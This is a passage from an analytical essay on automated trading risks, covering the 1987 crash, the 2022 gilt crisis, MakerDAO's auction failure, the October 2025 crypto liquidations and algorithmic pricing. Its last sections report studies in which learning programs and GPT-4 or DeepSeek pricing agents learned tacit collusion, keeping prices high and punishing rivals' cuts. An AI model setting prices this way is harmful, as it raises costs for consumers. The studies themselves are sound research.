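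Their result makes it plausible that the programs caused a large part of the crash, but the model is imprecise. It predicts a fall of 46% for 1929, when prices fell by 25%, and of 0.6% for the brief "flash crash" of 2010, when they fell by 5%. Kyle had also worked on the Brady Commission's staff, so the result is not a fully independent check on the Commission's conclusions.

### Why so few investors bought

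If a program sells shares for mechanical reasons, the companies are worth as much as before, so other investors should be glad to buy at a lower price. Two explanations for why they didn't buy start from the information they lacked.

*An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987), dated August 1987, two months before the crash, explains how hedging programs can hide planned sales that put options would reveal. When investors buy put options on an exchange, heavy demand raises the options' price. Everyone can then infer from the price how many investors plan to sell if the market falls. Buyers can also see what their insurance really costs, which may deter some of them. A program that imitates an option gives no such warning, because no one sees its sell orders until the market has already fallen.

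Grossman's model has three dates. At the first, an unknown fraction of investors adopts the insurance program, and other investors decide how much money to keep ready for bargains. Keeping money ready means giving up the return on investments they can't sell at short notice, such as mortgages. At the second date, news arrives and the programs trade. At the third, the price returns to the level that the news justifies. If few investors expected the program trades, too little money is available at the second date, and the price moves too far. In the version that Grossman (1988) published after the crash, the argument still depends on the missing option market.

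*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) offers another explanation, in which investors learn from prices. Investors who see the market fall by 10% for no obvious reason may suspect that the sellers know something and decide not to buy, but they have no reason to suspect this if they know that a program is selling. In the model, *k* is therefore much higher when nobody can tell that the selling isn't based on new information. According to Jacobs, Gennotte and Leland calculated that if programs insure 5% of the market, prices could fall by 30% when other investors are unaware of the programs and by only 1% when they are fully informed.

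Those results come from a model, not from measurements, but they show how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. Sales that investors understand may barely move the price, while unexplained sales of the same size may cause a crash. Leland argued in 1988 that the sales were too small to matter, but by 1990 he had co-authored a theory in which small sales could matter a great deal.

The obvious remedy is to announce program trades in advance, which brokers call sunshine trading. Some had tried it before the crash. Critics replied that other traders would sell ahead of the announced order, and the Brady Commission's account of the weekend before 19 October shows this risk was real. In Grossman's model, an announcement helps only if it comes early enough for buyers to free up money. A trader who learns on Friday that portfolio insurers must sell on Monday can sell too, but a pension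 fund with its money in mortgages can't free it in time to buy.

### The British pension-fund crisis of 2022

The 2022 crisis in British government bonds, known as gilts, followed the same pattern. British company pension schemes that promise fixed benefits have to plan decades ahead. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, give the example of a scheme that owes a pensioner £100 in today's money in 40 years. With inflation at 2% and interest at 3%, the scheme must set aside £67.70 now. If the interest rate drops to 2%, it must set aside the full £100.

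Long-dated gilts protect against this because their price rises when interest rates fall. But a scheme that spends all its money on gilts cannot buy shares or other investments that might earn more. Many schemes therefore used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the scheme's own money could pay for. The local guarantee was that the value of the gilts would move with the value of the pensions.

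Suppose a fund takes £100 from a pension scheme, borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. Its assets are twice its capital. If the yield on a 20-year gilt rises by one percentage point, its price falls by roughly 20%. The fund's gilts are now worth £160, its capital is £60, and its ratio of assets to capital has risen to 2.67. To bring the ratio back to 2, the fund must sell £40 of gilts and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan.

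This is constant-proportion insurance again, with the debt as the floor and the target ratio as *m*. The fund sells (2 − 1) × 20% of £200, which is £40. The loop gain has the same formula.

On 23 September 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Yields on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four days. The funds had borrowed mostly through repo, short-term loans secured by gilts, and lenders demanded more collateral as the gilts lost value. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, estimates that LDI investors faced calls for about £66 billion before the Bank stepped in, around 80% of it on repo. Over the crisis they sold £25.3 billion of gilts. Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023) found that firms with more repo and swap exposure sold more.

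The pension schemes were not short of money, because higher interest rates had reduced the cost of their promises by more than they reduced the value of their assets. In the example, a payment of £20 from the scheme would have restored the fund's ratio without any sale. But trustees often had to approve such payments formally, and the funds needed the money at very short notice. In pooled funds, which often served more than 20 small schemes, each scheme could also wait for the others to pay first. Pinter and colleagues found that the share of gilts sold was about 13 percentage points higher for pooled funds than for funds with a single client.

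To separate the effect of forced sales from that of the mini-budget, they compared pairs of gilts with nearly the same maturity in the same hour. Bad news about government finances should lower both prices equally, so something else must explain any gap between a gilt that LDI funds held heavily and one that they did not. The gap peaked at about 7% on their most cautious estimate and had disappeared by the end of October. From this they calculate that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts in the days after the mini-budget. Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024) adds that 7% may be too low, because the comparison misses any effect the sales had on gilts in general.

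If forced sales caused half of the total fall, the formula for the total gives a loop gain of about one half. The gain may have been higher, since the Bank of England intervened before the process had ended. This evidence is much better than anything available for 1987, because Pinter and colleagues could see almost every gilt trade and could use the gap between similar bonds to estimate what would have happened without forced sales.

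As in 1987, investors who could have bought held back. Hedge funds had money to spend because they had made large profits betting on falling gilt prices, but the trading data suggest that some of them waited for the price to reach its lowest point. They probably understood the reason for the sales well enough, but knowing that a sale carries no news does not give a buyer a reason to hurry. Gennotte and Leland's explanation therefore fits the gilt crisis poorly.

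From 28 September to 14 October, the Bank of England bought gilts to stop the spiral. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the purchases as a temporary and targeted backstop. They were awkward because the Bank was raising interest rates to fight inflation of over 10%, and buying bonds normally has the opposite effect. *Stable gilts and stable prices* (Bandera and Stevens, 2024) found that the purchases steadied the market without materially weakening the fight against inflation. Pinter and colleagues think the fixed end date helped, because it gave trustees a deadline for sending money and private buyers a reason to stop waiting.

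### Rules for the whole system

Financial regulators used to focus on whether each firm was sound, an approach called microprudential regulation. Macroprudential regulation also covers how firms affect one another. *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy* (Wilkins, 2024) is a paper on the lessons of the gilt crisis by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Wilkins recalls that the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had already shown that firm-level rules and monetary policy were not enough.

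Suppose a regulator requires each LDI fund to prove that it can survive a 10% fall in gilt prices, and every fund passes by showing that it would sell some gilts. When prices fall by 10%, all the funds sell, a loop gain of one half turns the fall into 20%, and some funds may fail. If the rule instead requires each fund to survive without selling, by holding spare cash or collateral, the fall stays at 10%. For the fund with £200 of gilts, £10 in reserve would be enough. But the rule protects a fund only if the others also obey it, because a fund with reserves for a 10% fall may still be forced to sell if sales by other funds turn that fall into 20%.

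Limits on borrowing reduce the loop gain directly by lowering *m*. Cryptocurrency lending also forces sales when collateral loses value, so the question of how much each borrower may owe arises there too.

In 1988 the Task Force proposed rules for the system as a whole, though it didn't use the word macroprudential. It wanted a single agency to oversee shares, futures and options together, because portfolio insurers had wrongly treated futures as a separate market with its own buyers, a mistake it called an "illusion of liquidity". It also recommended consistent collateral requirements across the markets and a record of who ultimately placed each trade and when.

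The Task Force's best-known proposal was circuit breakers, which halt trading under rules set in advance. A halt gives firms time to settle their debts and gives buyers time to find money and judge what shares are worth. If investors know that trading can be halted, fewer of them will rely on being able to sell huge amounts at once. The Task Force insisted that markets coordinate their halts, because closing one market sends sellers to the next. It accepted that halts trap some investors, but pointed out that jammed phone lines and overloaded order systems had trapped investors anyway in October 1987.

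A trading halt can help the market but break an individual fund's guarantee. The insurance theorem holds only if prices fall by no more than 1/*m* between trades, and a program cannot trade during a halt. If prices reopen 30% lower, a fund with *m* set to 4 is below its floor. To prevent this, the fund's vendor would have to include the exchange's rules in the world model and choose a smaller *m*.

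### Official warnings about AI traders

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected AI to bring large benefits to the financial system, such as higher productivity and services better suited to each customer. It also warned that more firms may take similar positions if they use similar models and data, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. In a crisis, these firms could all sell together and push prices down further. AI could instead reduce this risk if it improves risk management or tailors investment strategies more closely to each client, because investors would then have less reason to trade alike.

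A year later, the Bank and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, warned that firms were using AI in trading and in assessing credit risk (Jakubowski 2026, *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In a letter published in April 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected this and described scenario analysis and simulations already under way. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with authorities in other countries on how AI agents might affect trading. The tests focus on herding, in which many traders copy one another or react alike. This danger differs from collusion, where trading algorithms would learn to act together because it is profitable.

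The evidence for these warnings comes mostly from older, simpler programs. It may be harder to estimate how much AI traders would sell. A regulator in 1987 could in principle have asked each vendor for its formula and added up the sales that a 10% fall would trigger. The formula for constant-proportion insurance fits on one line, but a firm that trades with a large neural network may not know how much it would sell after a fall unlike any in the training data. Simulations can supply some of the missing figures if regulators also know which firms rely on the same models and how much money each firm manages.

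## A formally verified lending system in a market crash

MakerDAO is a lending system that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency, mostly Ethereum's own currency, ether, and receive Dai, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Like the gilt funds of 2022, the system has to sell assets when their price falls. But anyone could read its selling rules in advance, and its developers had machine-checked proofs that the core programs followed their specifications. In March 2020, less than four months after this version launched, the programs auctioned about $8.3 million of ether for almost nothing.

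### Loans and auctions

The programs, called smart contracts, run exactly as written whenever somebody sends them a transaction. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on settings such as auction length. They also bear the losses, because the system can raise money by creating and selling new MKR, which dilutes their holdings.

Kjäer (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System*, explains how a loan works. Each borrower has a vault, which records a deposit and a debt, and ether in a vault must be worth at least 150% of the debt. Suppose a borrower deposits 50 ether at a price of $200 and borrows 5,000 Dai. If ether falls below $150, the deposit is worth less than $7,500 and anyone can trigger a liquidation. The system then seizes the ether and auctions it to raise 5,650 Dai, which is the debt plus a 13% penalty.

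At first, bidders offer rising amounts of Dai for all 50 ether. Once a bid reaches 5,650 Dai, they compete by offering to accept less ether for that sum. At a market price of $149, the winner should take about 38 ether, and the borrower gets the other 12 back.

Most bidders are automated programs, called keepers, that try to buy slightly below the market price. The system gets that price from a group of outside sources. It takes the median of their reports and waits an hour before using it, so that borrowers have time to repay or deposit more collateral.

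### What MakerDAO had proved

MakerDAO announced in *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (October 2019) that it had formally verified its core contracts. The finished proofs listed on its *Formal Verification* page cover the core accounting, the Dai token, the auctions and the emergency shutdown. They apply to the compiled code that Ethereum runs, so they would also catch errors introduced by the compiler.

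DappHub's *k-dss*, the public collection of these specifications, explains one for a function called "heal", which cancels Dai against bad debt, meaning debt that no longer has collateral behind it. In words, the specification has two parts:

- The function succeeds if and only if the caller has permission and none of the subtractions takes a stored number out of its allowed range.
- When it succeeds, four stored numbers fall by the same amount: one account's Dai, one account's bad debt, and the system's totals for each.

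Software turns this into two claims, one about success and one about failure. A prover then checks both claims for all inputs by following every possible path through the compiled code.

These proofs assumed little about people. Anyone could call any function, with any input, at any time, so the world model was nondeterministic, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. But such a model includes the case in which nobody bids, so nobody could have proved from the code alone that an auction raises enough money. That also requires several rival bidders with Dai to spend, network fees low enough for their bids to get through, and prices that keep up with the market, all of which lay outside the proofs.

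MakerDAO acknowledged that formal verification "isn't a silver bullet". A public reward scheme had turned up one critical bug and three other serious ones, which came from unwanted interactions between modules. But Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited the code, reported that verification had removed many of the easier vulnerabilities.

### The crash of 12 March 2020

According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, ether fell 43% in a day, from $194 to $111, as panic about the coronavirus spread. Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time, and users compete for space by offering higher fees. So many people rushed to trade that the day's average fee rate rose more than sixfold.

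Price reports had to wait in the same queue. At one point MakerDAO's feed gave a price of $166 when ether was trading at about $130. Glassnode calls this a failure, while MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) argues that the feeds worked properly apart from the delay, which gave borrowers extra time. The delay helped some borrowers, but it also caused the reported price to fall by more than 20% in one step, which made many vaults unsafe at the same time. Some borrowers had paid for services that top up a vault when it gets close to its limit, but this single drop took vaults past both the level at which these services act and the 150% limit.

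Only about four keepers were active. The Maker Foundation's keeper had technical trouble and could not bid for several hours; the foundation had developed the system. Another ran out of Dai. The remaining two began bidding tiny fractions of a Dai, which MakerDAO calls zero bids.

According to Kjäer, even keepers with money struggled to compete because many of their programs offered fees that were too low and did not check whether a bid had gone through. Ethereum processes each account's transactions in order, so one stuck bid could block all the later ones from that account, even those with a higher fee.

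Dai was scarce. A keeper with the leading bid could not use the Dai it had bid elsewhere until someone outbid it or the auction ended, and a winner had to sell the ether before bidding again. Borrowers also needed Dai to repay their loans, and its price rose as high as $1.13. At that price, a debt of 5,000 Dai cost about $5,650 to repay, although the system still counted each Dai as one dollar when it checked a vault. Nine months earlier, *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) had modelled a spiral in which forced repayments make Dai more expensive, which makes the remaining debts harder to repay. A later version of the paper reports that borrowers who repaid during the crash paid about $1.10 for each Dai.

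An auction ended if nobody raised the leading bid for ten minutes, so a keeper could offer almost nothing for a lot of up to 50 ether and win it if no rival's bid got through in time. By Kjäer's count, nearly 800 auctions ended between 3 pm and 4 pm, and at least three quarters of them sold ether for close to zero. Bidding recovered in the evening, but at least half of the auctions that ended between 1 am and 2 am also sold ether for close to zero.

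Someone may have worsened the congestion on purpose. Kjäer cites an analysis in which attackers flooded the queue with useless transactions to keep other bidders out. MakerDAO said in April 2020 that it had too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

### The size of the loss

The figures usually cited for zero bids come from a research team called Whiterabbit. Anthony Xie, the founder of a cryptocurrency trading tool, quoted them in an opinion article for CoinDesk. Other sources counted different things.

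| Source | Auctions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO | 4,447, from about 1,200 vaults | Shortfall of just over 5.4 million Dai |
| Kjäer | 4,094, ether only | 29.6% raised the full debt and penalty |
| Whiterabbit, quoted by Xie | 3,994 | 1,462 zero bids won ether worth $8.325 million |
| Glassnode | No total | At least $4.5 million of Dai without backing |

The 1,462 zero-bid auctions are 36.6% of the auctions Whiterabbit counted and 33% of those MakerDAO counted. MakerDAO's count is probably higher than Kjäer's because the system also accepted another cryptocurrency as collateral. Kjäer's 29.6% figure makes the auctions look slightly worse than they were, since some of the other auctions may have covered the debt but not the penalty.

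MakerDAO's figure for the shortfall is better than Glassnode's, which was an early minimum. MakerDAO's figure also fits the value of the lost ether. At a collateral ratio of 150%, $8.3 million of ether backs about 5.5 million Dai of debt. The remaining amount, nearly $3 million, was the safety margin, most of which borrowers should have got back.

*Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) puts the value of all the auctions on 12 March at only about $10.4 million. If that were the market value of the collateral, the auctions without zero bids would have offered about $800 of ether each, compared with $5,700 in the zero-bid auctions. The $10.4 million total and the value of the zero-bid ether therefore probably measure different things. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) calculates that MakerDAO's liquidators made $13.13 million in profit that month, which is more than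 the value of the zero-bid ether, presumably because other lots also sold cheaply.

The system made up the shortfall as its rules required. By 29 March it had created and sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai. MKR holders therefore paid for most of the unbacked Dai, while the borrowers lost their safety margins.

### Whether the contracts broke their specifications

MakerDAO's auction contract, *Flipper*, requires each new bid to beat the last one by a set percentage but sets no minimum price, according to its documentation. If time runs out before the bids reach the target, the leading bidder gets the ether and the unpaid part becomes bad debt. The documentation now online describes a post-crash version, but Kjäer found that later versions kept the same basic auction logic.

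The specification therefore permitted a winning bid of almost zero. The contracts liquidated vaults that were unsafe at the reported price, closed auctions on time, recorded the unpaid debts and created MKR to cover them. No account of the crash describes a contract violating its specification. Xie, who thought MakerDAO should compensate the victims, agreed that the system "did not technically malfunction".

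The ten-minute limit was a setting that MKR holders could change. Xie reports that angry users asked why the holders had cut it from three days. A proof that covers every value of a setting is useful because nobody has to redo it after a vote, but it doesn't help voters choose a safe value.

Kjäer later wrote down five requirements for the liquidation system, the first two being that auctions cover the debt and that they achieve a fair price. Before the crash, 97% of ether auctions covered the debt. Excluding 12 and 13 March, the median auction over the year studied raised about 97% of the market price. When auctions meet these requirements on ordinary days, it is easy to assume that the code guarantees they always will.

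Someone could have proved, for example, that two rival keepers will bid each other up close to the market price of ether if they value it at that price, have enough Dai and can always get a bid through within ten minutes. These conditions are reasonable for a single liquidation in a calm week. But if each of the 800 auctions in the worst hour offered 50 ether worth $130 each, keepers would have needed almost 4 million Dai to meet the auctions' targets. The fall in ether's price that caused so many auctions also congested the network and left the keepers short of Dai.

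This failure resembles that of the 200,000 home batteries, which together moved a price that each controller treated as fixed. Every vault's liquidation rule depended on finding buyers, and became unsafe when about 1,200 vaults needed the same few buyers.

### The redesigned auctions

MKR holders changed the settings within days. They extended the ten-minute limit to six hours, raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether, and accepted USDC, a token backed by dollars, as collateral. The longer limit gave rival bids more time to arrive but also tied up the leading bidder's Dai for longer. To stop keepers running out again, a later version limited the total debt at auction to 20 million Dai. The most Kjäer found at auction under this limit was about 392,000 Dai, so the limit had not been tested by the end of the study in November 2020. From 17 March until then, all 356 ether auctions covered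 their debts.

MakerDAO fully redesigned its auctions in 2021. According to *StableSims* (2022), the two reasons were that bidders had to lock up their Dai and that a near-zero bid could go unchallenged. Under the new rules, set out in *MIP45* (2021), the price starts above the market and falls until somebody buys. Buyers can take part of a lot and receive it at once. They can also sell the ether elsewhere and pay with the proceeds in the same transaction, so they don't need any Dai of their own. If the price falls too far, the auction stops until somebody restarts it with a new price from the feed.

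This largely removes the risk of giving ether away, but it makes the auctions depend more on the price feed. In the examples in *MIP45*, an auction starts 20% above the feed's price and stops at 60% of its starting price. With the feed stuck at $166, as it was on 12 March, an auction would start at $199 and stop just below $120. It could sell ether at the market price of $130, but not at the day's low of $111. A failed auction leaves the debt uncovered while ether's price may keep falling, but it does less harm than giving the ether away.

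The auditing firm ChainSecurity reviewed the new code in early 2021. Its report, *Code Assessment of Liquidations 2.0 Smart Contracts*, describes the price feeds as "extremely trusted", because wrong prices could liquidate every vault in the system. ChainSecurity did not assess the choice of settings. According to MakerDAO's *Liquidations 2.0* page, the project hired another company, Gauntlet, to assess them with economic simulations.

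ChainSecurity found, among other errors, that if an auction sold all its collateral without raising enough to cover the debt, the unpaid debt still counted towards the limit on debt at auction. In a crash, a series of failed auctions could have used up the limit and blocked new ones when they were most needed. The developers corrected this error before the launch.

### An accounting equation that did not always hold

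In 2022 a different kind of error came to light. Barry and Kirstein, in *When Invariants Aren't*, describe a rule called the Fundamental Equation of Dai:

total Dai = total debt of all vaults + bad debt.

MakerDAO's developers had relied on this equation since 2018 and believed they could prove it. When they tried, an automatic prover from the company Certora found a counterexample. The proof by induction failed because one function did not preserve the equation.

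The main accounting contract stores a base debt for each type of collateral and multiplies it by a growth factor, so that it can charge interest without updating every vault. If the base debt is 100 and the factor is 1.1, borrowers owe 110 Dai. A function called "fold" can change the factor. If it sets the factor to zero, the debt and the total Dai both fall by 110, and the equation still holds. Another function, "init", sets up new types of collateral, and it treats a type as new if its factor is zero. If somebody now calls "init" for this collateral, the factor becomes 1, and borrowers owe 100 Dai that nobody issued.

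The original proofs covered each function separately, so they could all be correct even though this sequence of calls broke the equation. Only MakerDAO's governance and a few trusted contracts could make the calls, and governance could already do worse damage in other ways. Barry and Kirstein report that no money was at risk and that future versions on other blockchains would include a fix.

This was an ordinary mistake about the code. The equation refers only to numbers that the contract stores, a prover found the exception without any model of a market, and changing a few lines makes the equation true. The auction failure of March 2020, however, never violated the equation, because each liquidation moved a debt from the vaults' total to the bad debt, and the debt stayed there if the auction raised nothing. Proofs that cover many functions or contracts together can catch errors like the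 one in "init", and some newer tools also check economic properties of combined contracts.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

A much larger wave of forced selling began on 10 October 2025, after the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges closed over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours.

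Much of this trading was in perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let people bet on a price mostly with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to buy a $10,000 contract loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange tries to close the position before then. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, notes that there is surprisingly little formal research on how well these exchanges withstand high leverage.

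Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, calculated the loop gain on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade:

loop gain = *k* × *ρ*.

Here *k* is the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar of forced selling, and *ρ* is the forced selling that a price fall triggers, divided by the size of the fall. In the worst half-hour, a 1% fall triggered about $59 million of forced sales, and sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2%. The loop gain was therefore about 0.2, far below the level at which a crash sustains itself.

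A second calculation gives a similar result. Forced sales on Hyperliquid's open market came to $644 million in the first half-hour and $733 million in total over almost 16 hours. If the first amount was the original shock, reactions to it added 14%, which implies a loop gain of about 0.12. But automated traders can react to each other within seconds, so some of the selling in the first half-hour was probably already a reaction, and this second estimate is probably too low.

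Both estimates cover only one exchange, Hyperliquid. Sales there can lower prices on other exchanges and trigger forced sales, which can then push Hyperliquid's prices down further. Garcia Seuma accepts that the gain for the whole market could be higher. Hyperliquid's backstop also held the gain down by absorbing 63% of the forced selling without passing it to the open market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million out of $641 million.

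The exchange also used auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of winning traders when the losers cannot pay. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total at about $2.05 billion for the day, concentrated in five minutes. Auto-deleveraging keeps an exchange solvent, but a trader who held a closed position as a hedge loses that protection during a crash.

The crash again involved two of the three assumptions that had failed at MakerDAO, those about buyers and prices. Buyers became scarce, and sales on Hyperliquid moved the price three to nine times as much as normal. Prices were also a problem at Binance, a larger exchange that had not yet started using an outside feed to value collateral. It later reimbursed $283 million. Network fees, the third assumption, play no part in Garcia Seuma's account.

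Hyperliquid's rules specified who would take the losing positions if ordinary buyers stayed away, whereas MakerDAO's rules in March 2020 relied on whichever keepers could still bid. With a backstop, one can prove solvency without assuming that buyers will appear, but only by assuming that the backstop and the winning traders can absorb the losses.

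## Pricing software that keeps prices high without an agreement

In the stock market and at MakerDAO, automated selling helped drive prices down within hours. Pricing software can do less visible harm by keeping prices higher than they would be if shops competed, even when each shop's program works properly, obeys the law and stays within its owner's limits.

The local guarantee here is that the software complies with competition law, which forbids rivals to agree on prices. A company may be able to show that its software never contacts a competitor. But rivals can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that competition authorities are fairly lenient about it, partly because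 they think it is extremely difficult for people. In the paper's experiments, simple programs routinely learned to collude this way.

### How two learning programs reach a high price

The programs used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

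new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation).

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on the future. Suppose a cell holds 5.5. The program charges that cell's price, earns 0.32 and reaches a situation whose best cell holds 6. With *α* at 0.15 and *δ* at 0.95, the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.5 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.58. The program picks prices at random at first, then more and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

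Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market. The firms sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 per unit to make, and customers could also buy nothing. Each program chose from 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. If each firm chose its best price for a single period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

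They measured profit gain on a scale from 0% at the competitive profit to 100% at the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%, which under their demand formula means each firm earned about 44% more than under competition.

High prices could also come from programs that have learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The forced cut reduced the first program's profit over time by 3% to 4%, and more than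 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

A price cut wins customers at once, which raises the profit term in the formula. But it leads to a situation where the other program charges less, so the best estimate there is lower. After enough trials, the table's cell for cutting the price holds a smaller number than the cell for keeping it high. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, or made them count only immediate profit, the profit gain was small.

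### Whether such learning is too slow or too fragile

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues accept that this limits how far their results apply in practice, although profits began to rise much earlier.

A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the training transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. It also fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

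Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add that competitors could easily exploit programs of this kind, which gives firms another reason not to use them. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs were hard to exploit once they had finished learning, but did not settle what a clever rival could do while they were still learning.

Prices can also rise through a statistical mistake. Suppose a program estimates demand from its own prices and sales without accounting for its competitors' prices. If those prices tend to rise when its own does, it loses few customers with each increase, so it underestimates how much customers care about price and charges more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses errors of this type and tests them in a model calibrated to US apartment rents. This mechanism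 involves no punishment, so a regulator who looked only for punishment would miss it.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software spread.

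A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing anyway, which would distort a simple comparison. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, since a national decision depends less on conditions in one town.

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, although software that merely set prices more skilfully should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an August 2020 draft of the study, the increase was 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted, and there was no change where only one had. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

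The study cannot show what the software was doing, and a year's delay could have other causes, such as managers slowly coming to trust it. But it weakens the objection about speed, because stations change their prices many times a day and the effect appeared within a few years. Fish and colleagues also cite Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing.

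### Language models that set prices

A language model's training text already covers competition, so the model needs no long training in pricing. Fish and colleagues placed two agents running on GPT-4 in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent received past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer.

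Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A lawyer would not read either sentence as an instruction to fix prices, so a regulator would struggle to write rules about wording.

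The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. They report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

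Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) objected in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that real competitors are rarely so alike. They ran similar experiments with the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one difference at a time. They told a "patient" agent to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
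| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices fell back when sellers differed in patience, data or method, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues report that high prices survived in their tests with different pricing agents, so mixing programs does not reliably lower prices. The table also gives little reason to expect lower prices in markets where two or three sellers buy the same pricing software from the same supplier. Margins rose at German petrol stations in roughly this situation.

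Keppo and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are useful to an owner who wants to compete, but one who benefits from high prices has no reason to add them.

### Traders who learn to hold back

Slow learning matters less in finance because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, millions of interactions can take place in days or even hours. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders have private information about what an asset is worth. A large purchase pushes the price up and reveals some of that information. The traders therefore earn the most in total if all of them buy cautiously, but each could earn more by buying a little extra. When Q-learning programs acted as the traders, profits stayed above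 the competitive level even though the programs did not communicate.

They found two mechanisms. In one, the programs trade lightly until a price movement suggests somebody has traded heavily, and then all trade heavily for a while. This works only if the market is calm enough for such a movement to stand out. The other is a bias in learning. A program that trades heavily and loses money through bad luck may rate that strategy lower and rarely try it again, so the programs gradually become more cautious. In both cases they trade too little, whereas the hedging programs of 1987 all sold too much at once. Other investors lose because prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

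Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complained that Dou and colleagues used variants of the word "collusion" 322 times in 44 pages about traders who had made no agreement. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and a court might agree. But the label doesn't change how much investors lose when they trade with these programs. The study has a more serious limitation, which is that its result comes from a simulated market, and nobody has shown that real trading programs behave this way.

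### Auditing a seller for regret

If the absence of an agreement guarantees so little, an engineer might try to prove that a program competes. The leading candidate for such a proof is the no-regret property. It compares what a program earned with what the best single fixed price would have earned against the same competitor's prices. If *pₜ* is the program's price in period *t*, *qₜ* is the competitor's, and *u* is the program's profit, then

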